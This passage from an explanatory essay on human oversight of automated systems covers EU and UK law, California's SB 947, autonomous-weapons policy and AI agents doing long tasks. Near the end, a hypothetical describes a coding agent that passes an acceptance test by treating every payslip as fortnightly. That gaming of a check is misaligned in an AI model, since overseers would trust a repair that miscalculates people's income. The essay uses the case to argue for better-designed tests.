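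Neither article mentions time. "Support" could include it, since an officer with 72 seconds for each file can hardly interpret every output correctly, but a court would have to read the word that way. The item on automation bias is weaker still, because an officer can remember that people over-rely on machines and still over-rely on this one. Green's objection that governments require oversight without evidence that people can do it well applies here too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough.

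The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of the system's false matches. If their errors are independent, they will both accept only 9% of those matches. But the figure could approach 30% if the second reviewer knows that the first has agreed, or if the two faces are so alike that they would fool almost anyone. A deployer that showed the second reviewer the first one's answer would therefore lose much of the benefit of the second check.

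EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the check where people need it most. When police use biometric identification on recorded material, a weaker rule bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of the system. This again raises the difficulty with "solely".

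None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that duties for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030. An applicant refused a benefit in the meantime can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if she can show that it covers her case.

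### Firing workers in California

On 31 August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 947, a bill on automated systems that employers use to manage workers, which tries to specify what a human reviewer must do. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it the No Robo Bosses Act, and his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* describes it as potentially the first such law in the United States. The bill went to Governor Gavin Newsom for his signature. If he signed it, the duties would start on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

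California's SB 947 would prohibit employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Employers that rely *primarily* on one would have to give workers notices and access to data, and have a person review the decision. According to a legislative analysis from before the final vote (California Legislature, *SB 947*), the reviewer would have to investigate independently and gather information that supports the decision, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's own work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. These rules would also apply to "deactivation", in which an app-based company cuts off a worker's access to jobs, according to the analysis.

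A warehouse system might recommend dismissing a packer because his scanner recorded two idle hours. A manager could satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by looking at the two hours on her screen and confirming the dismissal. The rule for primary reliance would require her to look for other evidence, and she might learn from one of the packer's colleagues that the scanner had broken and the packer had spent the time loading a lorry by hand.

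The requirement for independent evidence gives the reviewer the information she most needs, which is information the machine doesn't have. It is also expensive. If a system flags 1,000 workers a year and each investigation takes three hours, the employer must pay for 3,000 hours of work, or 75 weeks of 40 hours. An employer could save money by flagging fewer people, which would be welcome. It could also claim to have relied only partly on the system, and the worker would then have to find out what really persuaded his manager.

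### How a nominal reviewer defeats these rules

A nominal reviewer can leave the person affected worse off than if nobody had reviewed the decision. If a system refuses a loan with no human involvement, Article 22 applies, and the applicant can demand an explanation and human intervention. If a clerk approves the same refusal without reading it, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated. The applicant then risks losing both rights, and the clerk may be blamed if the refusal was wrong.

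European data protection authorities anticipated this argument. In guidelines on the GDPR revised in 2018, they said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They wanted a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, the clerk's approval does not count. Under the SCHUFA judgment, even a separate company's decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22 if it nearly always follows the score.

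The difficulty is proving what the clerk did. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 refusals, of which 20 are wrong, and consider three reviewers:

| Reviewer | Refusals overturned | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and makes no mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Overturns 20 files chosen at random | 20 | 0.4 on average |

A regulator that looked only at how often reviewers agree with the system would see 98% agreement from both the perfect reviewer and the random one, and 100% from the reviewer who approves everything. If the system is usually right, neither high agreement nor occasional disagreement shows whether a reviewer is exercising real judgment. The finding in the SCHUFA case that banks nearly always refuse people with low scores has the same limitation, because careful bankers might also have refused most of those people.

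A better question is whether the outcome would have changed if the machine had been wrong. Tests on old applications can show this, and a regulator could demand the results. It could also check what reviewers opened, how long they spent on each file and whether their managers penalised them for disagreeing with the machine. These records can't prove that an officer used her judgment, but they can show that she didn't, for example if she opened none of 400 files. Real human involvement requires at least information from outside the system, enough time to use it and the power to change the result. The rules mostly mention the power to change the result. California's bill comes closest to requiring outside information, and none of the provisions sets a minimum time for review.

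### Who drives at each SAE level

A car cannot wait while a person investigates whether to brake, so driving needs another way to divide the work. The car industry uses J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. It defines six levels of automation according to who performs the driving task, who provides the fallback and in what conditions the system can operate. The driving task means steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. The fallback is what must happen when the system fails or reaches its limits, such as taking the wheel or bringing the car to a safe stop.

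| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

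The most important change comes between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer itself on a motorway, but its driver has to watch the road the entire time. At level 3 she can do something else, as long as she is ready to take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car must drive without her help, even if she is asleep, but it may be limited to certain roads or good weather.

The levels describe what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, not how well it drives. A slow shuttle that follows one route around a campus could be level 4, while a much more capable car that needs an attentive driver is level 2. A manufacturer can therefore improve a level 2 system until it hardly ever needs help and still require the driver to watch it. Bainbridge's work suggests that the driver will do this worse as the system gets better.

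SAE's levels also don't determine who is legally responsible. A level 3 car might reach its system's limit, signal the person to take over, and crash seconds later, before she understands the problem. The standard makes taking over her task, but a court would still have to consider whether she had a fair chance to do it.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one of these differences a legal boundary, roughly between levels 2 and 3. According to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if its equipment controls it and it travels safely and legally with nobody monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate driving intervention". A car that relies on an attentive driver fails this test, however well it performs. The Uber car in Tempe would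 have failed because Uber put an operator in it to watch the road.

When a person in the driver's seat switches on an authorised feature that needs someone in the car, she stops being the driver and becomes the *user-in-charge*. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* quotes the definition, which covers someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but not controlling it. The UK government told Parliament in December 2025 that a user-in-charge will not be responsible for how the vehicle drives while the feature is on. She therefore commits no offence if the car runs a red light while she is reading, but she does if she switches the feature off and runs one herself.

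Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which takes over responsibility for the driving. This will usually be the manufacturer or developer that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Ministers will be able to issue notices if a company breaks its obligations and road users suffer loss, damage or annoyance. A licensed operator will be responsible for vehicles without a user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, during their journeys.

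Compensation is handled separately, under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer must pay people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist can therefore be compensated without proving which line of software failed. The self-driving entity still has to answer to the regulator for how its car drove.

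The user-in-charge keeps one driving duty. If the car needs to hand over control, it issues a *transition demand*, which gives her a limited time to take the wheel. A car at 70 miles an hour covers over 300 metres in ten seconds, and someone who has been reading needs part of that time to work out where she is and what is wrong. A short deadline would turn her back into a moral crumple zone, because she would be responsible again before she could respond effectively. A handover like HAVEit's, in which the car stops safely if nobody takes over, would be much fairer. Whether the British scheme treats her fairly will depend largely on how much time regulators require and what cars must do if she doesn't respond.

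Most of this is still to come. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the government is bringing it into force in stages:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2026 | The rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force |
| 9 September 2026 | A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed |
| 7 January 2027 | Restrictions on marketing terms take effect |
| Second half of 2027 | The government expects to implement the Act in full, including authorisation |

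The first date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. The safety principles will set the standard that cars must meet. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, their aim is for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government can't authorise vehicles until the authorisation scheme begins, so nobody in Britain can yet become a user-in-charge.

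The marketing rules aim to separate self-driving systems from driver assistance, which always needs a human driver in charge, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. Someone who buys a level 2 driver-assistance system because an advertisement made it sound autonomous may stop watching the road, like a passenger in a level 4 car, even though she is still legally responsible as the driver.

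### A Florida jury divides the blame

A crash in Florida shows how a court can divide responsibility when the law has not already shifted it. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). He had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

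In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. McGee's share was the other $86.4 million, but he was not a defendant and would not have to pay it. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, nearly twice the compensation award, even though the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver.

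Tesla had long argued that the driver is responsible when Autopilot is on. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the verdict as a warning that blaming the driver may not work with juries. It also cautions that a court might reduce the verdict or overturn it on appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Insurance Journal expected Tesla to appeal. A single jury's division of blame does not bind other courts.

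The verdict still divided responsibility better than the criminal case in Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the operator. McGee had control over the car and failed to use it. Tesla decided how the system kept drivers' attention and where they could use it, and drivers could change neither. Assigning each a percentage of the fault recognises both kinds of control. But the family waited more than six years after the crash for a verdict, and few victims can pay for a long trial against a car company. Britain's scheme establishes who is responsible before any crash, but it doesn't cover driver-assistance systems.

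### Liability for defective software

Product liability law applies on both sides of that boundary because it does not depend on who was driving. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will replace EU rules from 1985. It will make manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products "regardless of fault", in the words of Inside Privacy, and will count AI and other software as products. A carmaker could therefore have to pay for harm caused by a defect in a lane-keeping program even if its engineers had taken every reasonable precaution. This puts into law the idea that it can be fair to make someone pay for harm even if they don't deserve blame for it.

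The injured person normally still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is hard when the evidence is software she cannot inspect. The Directive gives claimants rights to disclosure and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances, as Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* explains. For example, a passenger injured when a car brakes for no reason on an empty road may not have to identify the faulty code.

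Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. With fewer than four months left, Baird (2026) counted three that had done so and twelve with draft legislation. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with member state transposition* notes that, following a correction to the original text, the Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, so two identical cars sold a month apart could fall under different rules.

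The Directive would probably not help someone whose benefits claim failed because of a misread payslip. It covers death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not financial loss alone. It also leaves victims free to use other national laws, including rules on contracts and negligence. For most people refused a loan or a benefit, the GDPR is likely to be more useful because it lets them contest the decision.

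### Which reading each law adopts

The laws adopt different readings of ultimate human responsibility, and two of them combine readings:

| Law or bill | Who has to do what | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, GDPR | A person takes part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Decision |
| Article 22, under its exceptions | A person intervenes if the individual asks | Answerability |
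| AI Act, general duty | Trained people can monitor, override and stop the system | Supervision |
| AI Act, biometric matches | Two people verify a match before anyone acts on it | Decision |
| California's SB 947 | A reviewer investigates before a dismissal that rests mainly on a machine's output | Decision |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A named company answers for the driving, and nobody has to watch | Answerability |
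| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer pays for harm from defects | Answerability, in part |

The entry for the Product Liability Directive needs the qualification because a manufacturer could compensate a victim without ever telling her why the car hit her, although disclosure in court may bring some of this out. The Florida verdict falls between two readings. The jury treated McGee as a supervisor who had failed in that role, but also held Tesla responsible for the system it had given him to supervise.

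Requiring a person to make the decision suits loans, jobs and benefits because there is usually time to investigate. It also places the duty on the organisation that deals with the individual. However, the organisation must pay a reviewer for every case, so it always has a reason to spend as little as possible on the review. Making a supplier responsible instead gives it a reason to prevent errors, because doing so saves it money.

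A legislator could apply the second technique to the benefits office as well. In the earlier invented figures, the system's errors cost an average of £100 per refusal, and the better officer's check avoids £30 of that, before counting the correct decisions she overturns. If the supplier had to pay for the losses and could halve the error rate by fixing how the system reads payslips, it would avoid £50 per refusal. That would give it a reason to fix the system, which it lacks when the officer takes the blame.

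This arrangement would have its own faults. A supplier that paid only for wrong refusals would save money by building a system that granted doubtful claims at the ministry's expense. The supplier should also not have to pay for losses caused by the ministry's eligibility rules. It can reasonably be liable for the misread payslip, but the office that sent the letter should still have to tell the applicant why her claim failed and reverse the refusal before she loses her home.

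## Human judgment over the use of force

Nobody can reverse a strike that has killed someone, whereas a benefits office can reverse a wrong refusal before the applicant loses her home. UNESCO's member states advised against ceding life and death decisions to machines. The US Department of Defense is more permissive. Its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lets weapons choose their own targets, as long as the people who command and operate them can still apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite of this directive, and a Senate committee tried to write "ultimate human responsibility" into law.

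### Who selects the target

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches these classes to having a human in, on or out of the loop.

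| Weapon | Who selects the target | The human is | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | In the loop | Not required |
| Operator-supervised | The weapon | On the loop | Required, except for some defensive uses |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | Out of the loop | Required, except for non-lethal uses such as jamming equipment |

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specifically the operator chooses the target. An operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected a target group, so a missile that homes in on that formation is semi-autonomous. If he sends the missile to look for any tank of a certain model, the missile selects the target and counts as autonomous.

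A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, rank them, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which to attack. An error in identifying a target can therefore reach the operator in the same way that the misread payslip reached the benefits officer.

The directive doesn't apply to mines, although a mine explodes without anyone selecting its victim. It also excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets.

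### Judgment without control of each strike

The required human judgment can come well before an attack. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own.

Suppose a commander sends ten drones to destroy air defence radars in an area of empty desert over the next two hours. She has checked that the area contains no civilian airport, she knows how the drones recognise a radar, and her lawyer has approved the plan. She does not see the individual radars before the drones hit them. Her judgment about the place, the time and the type of target could still satisfy the directive. If she sent the same drones over a city with an airport, she would need to know much more.

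Several requirements support this kind of advance judgment. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions off. People who authorise or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and use appropriate care.

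Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the setting requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

This review creates a perverse incentive because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. A developer can avoid the review by having an operator approve each target, even if the operator approves every suggested target. Similarly, a bank may avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk approve loan refusals without reading them.

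Another difficulty is that the directive doesn't define "appropriate". Some flexibility is sensible, since shooting down a missile over the sea calls for less deliberation than attacking a vehicle in a town. But without a minimum, it is hard to say when a commander has exercised too little judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to disagreement even about what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

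### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models in AI contracts. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, adds that the order implied the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. Lawful use is a broad category because Congress has not legislated on how the Pentagon uses AI models, and the Pentagon can change the directive on its own.

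In July 2025, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policy but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might become critical to national defence, but objected that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

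On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A district court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but an appeals court ruled against the company on 8 April. The Congressional Research Service says this ruling undid the injunction. By 1 October, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting.

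The dispute was mostly about what the Pentagon might do later. As of April, it was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that commanders answer to an elected government and a company does not. If a supplier could forbid a use of its model in the middle of a war, it would have a veto over the people responsible for the outcome. Pentagon officials reportedly began to worry about this when Anthropic asked how they were using Claude.

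Anthropic's position rests on the idea that a developer may know better than any general how its model fails. A company that sold a model for a use it considered unsafe would share responsibility for any resulting deaths. Amodei's objection could disappear if the models became reliable enough, since it didn't depend on any view about whether machines should ever be allowed to kill.

These two arguments are compatible, because a government can decide which weapons to use and a company can decline to supply one. Ending the contract would have respected both, but barring other contractors from working with Anthropic went further. The ban also gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet about their doubts, which commanders need to hear if they are to answer for the weapons they use.

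### From human approval to human monitoring

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it for a report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars and rivals' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

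A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's account and the doctrine can both be true, since the official described present practice and the doctrine is about the future. But the official's promise goes further than Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a human in the loop, and it doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

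The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI while respecting the chain of command. It never uses the phrase "human judgment". It makes commanders and agency heads accountable at every level for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but that passage doesn't mention wrongful killing.

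The memorandum also returns to the dispute with Anthropic. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets it as ordering the termination of contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower: it covers companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the new policy, and agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

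Under another clause, no company may be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on changes helps keep people answerable, because a commander can't answer for a weapon if its supplier alters it without telling her.

Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter a week later that a hurried rewrite could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He added that an ally might close its bases to American forces after such an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the military had not tested properly. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk.

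The new directive was due by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, as there seem to be no public reports that it issued the rewrite. A 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so members of Congress may find out before the public.

### "Ultimate human responsibility" in a defence bill

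On 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill. The bill would require the military to design and use covered systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Liang traces most of the committee's language to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to one that Kelly wrote with a member of the House.

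To "exercise" responsibility is an odd expression, because people normally exercise authority and bear responsibility. The concrete duties make the meaning clearer. According to Liang, the systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include ways to intervene or end an operation, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate data for monitoring
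- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- operate in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

Ultimate responsibility here mainly means supervision, and nobody would have to approve each strike. The records would also help hold someone accountable afterwards. The committee even urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

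The duty to allow supervision could still rule out some weapons. A drone that loses its radio link over enemy territory has no supervisor until the link returns. A timer that ends its mission might count as a way to terminate the operation, but it would not let anyone see what the drone was about to attack.

The bill would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by changing its own directive. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, which could make the duties much weaker in practice. Another section would require the Pentagon to study whether using AI erodes essential military skills, the problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

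For nuclear weapons, the committee adopted the decision reading. Its text would ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. A president could therefore personally decide to launch while relying on a machine to choose the targets or to predict what each strike would destroy.

The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would instruct the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it specifies less about what the update must contain.

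Neither version has become law. A vote to begin debate on the Senate bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the House passed its own bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise. According to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026), they were still negotiating on 28 November, so the fate of the Senate's language was undecided.

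If Congress doesn't pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November, will then take over the committees, and Reed is in line to chair the one that adopted his text. The provision could therefore return even if the negotiators drop it.

### Geneva and the 2028 date

A US law would bind only the United States. Countries have discussed international rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

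The parties already agree on a version of ultimate human responsibility. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that at their 2021 review conference they reaffirmed principles from 2019 that humans must bear responsibility for the use of these weapons at all times. They could not agree on binding limits, and Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations that year. States can endorse human responsibility while refusing a limit on autonomy because they take responsibility to mean that someone is accountable for an attack.

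The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

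The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A group of government experts will develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). It could become a binding protocol or remain voluntary. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

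### The case for binding limits and the case against

The International Committee of the Red Cross argues for limits on autonomous weapons because their effects can be unpredictable. A bullet follows a distinct path, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, which makes it hard for her to judge whether the attack will be lawful. The Red Cross would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could remain legal under these rules.

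Human Rights Watch adds that voluntary measures would open the way to widespread development and use. It has suggested negotiating a treaty outside the Convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, so that a few countries could not block it. But the countries building the most advanced weapons could refuse to join. A treaty might still affect them by making the weapons less acceptable, though that limit is slower and less certain.

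The United States has argued that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law already requires and encourage responsible conduct. The strongest version of the argument is that the law of war applies to every weapon, so a commander who sends a machine that can't tell soldiers from civilians into a town is already breaking the law. A new treaty would add little in that case, and it might ban weapons that turn out to hit the wrong people less often than human soldiers do. Opponents of a treaty can also argue that a country that waits for human approval could lose to one that acts faster without it, and that no treaty will reassure the first country unless inspectors can tell from a drone's hardware whether its software requires human approval.

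The need for speed is a convincing reason for autonomy in missile defence, but a much weaker one when the target is a person asleep in a building and there is time for people to decide whether to attack. The Red Cross's proposal would not restrict most missile defence, so speed is a weak argument against it unless the fighting is so fast that soldiers must also let machines target people.

The appeal to existing law is harder to assess, because the law limits how a commander may attack but is less clear about how well she must understand a learning system before relying on it. The experts could usefully settle this question by 2028, even if they disagree about a ban. However, an agreement that every party has to accept may be as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

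### An approval made in seconds

One arrangement between full autonomy and careful deliberation is for a person to approve each strike very quickly. Suppose 20 missiles are a minute away from a ship. An operator would have three seconds to approve each interception, so his approvals would add almost nothing. The important judgment came earlier, when the captain checked for civilian aircraft and switched the system on.

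Suppose that software recommends 60 buildings an hour for attack and an officer approves each one before a missile is launched. If it takes 15 minutes to look at fresh images and find out whether a building is a school, he can properly judge only four an hour and is relying on the software for the other 56. Yet the directive would class his missile as semi-autonomous and the ship's system as autonomous, even though the captain may have exercised more judgment than the officer did.

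An approval made in seconds can be a judgment if the question is narrow and the person can answer it without relying on the machine. A trained operator may need only a moment to see an airliner on a separate radar screen and refuse to fire. He can't decide in that time whether the men in a truck are soldiers, and automation bias makes him likely to accept the machine's classification.

In the new targeting doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time between detecting a target and attacking it. Much of that time can be saved without shortening the human decision. If analysts need 50 minutes to identify a target and a commander needs ten to decide, the process takes an hour. Software that cut the analysis to five minutes would reduce the total to 15 minutes and still leave the commander ten minutes to decide. Cutting her decision to ten seconds would save less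 than another ten minutes and remove most of the judgment.

Commanders may prefer to use the time they save to attack more targets. Neither the directive nor the Senate duties that Liang describes set a minimum time for a decision, and the EU's AI Act sets none for its overseers. A single minimum would be a poor rule for weapons, because a person may be able to spot an airliner in three seconds but need more than an hour to identify a man from the air.

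A test would be more useful, and Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could include wrong recommendations in these tests, present them at the pace of combat, and count how many the operators reject. It should run the same test on software that recommends targets, even if the software does not count as a weapon, because an operator who has a minute for each building depends on it almost completely.

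## AI agents that work for hours without approval

Someone who gives an AI agent a long task may see nothing until the agent finishes, whereas an officer who approves a strike in seconds at least sees each target first. Many programmers now work this way. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The tasks have also grown longer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That figure is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time, so the agent may finish much sooner or fail.

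### Setting the goal instead of approving the steps

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) separates four kinds of authority that a person or an AI agent can hold: to carry out a task, to break it into smaller tasks, to start new tasks, and to change how the work is organised. Someone who approves every step gives the agent only the authority to carry out tasks. Someone who gives it a single long instruction usually also lets it break the task into smaller ones, and often lets it start new tasks, because it has to respond to problems that nobody mentioned.

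Suppose the head of the benefits office learns that the system misreads payslips, and tells an agent to fix it overnight. By morning the agent has read the code, tried several repairs and produced a new version. She approved none of the steps, so her part in the work came almost entirely at the start. She set a goal, to calculate the correct weekly income from any payslip. She set limits: the agent had to work on a copy of the system, leave the eligibility rules alone and send no letters. She also chose an acceptance test, which required the new version to get the income right on 200 old applications before the office used it.

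If all 200 applicants were paid fortnightly, the agent could pass the test by treating every payslip as fortnightly. An applicant who earns £600 a week would then appear to earn £300 a week, and the office would pay her a benefit she doesn't qualify for. The mistake would be in the test, because the agent would have passed it and kept within its limits.

Zheng and colleagues expect this kind of failure at their level A4, where nobody approves the individual steps. Failures at that level come more often from errors in design or specification than from mistakes in carrying out the work. Setting goals can therefore be harder than approving decisions. An officer who approves a decision judges a particular file, whereas the head of the office has to imagine files she hasn't seen. She could improve the test by adding weekly and monthly payslips and hiding some cases from the agent so that it couldn't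 fit its repair to them.

### What the laboratories say about their own research

AI companies use agents heavily to develop their next models, so their research is a good place to see how much people have handed over. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this work its model Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research non-profit. The shares below follow from the figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

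| Level | Division of the work | Share at Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | AI has no part at AL0, and less than a collaborator's part at the next two levels | Under 10% |
| AL3 | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4 | AI "leads": it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
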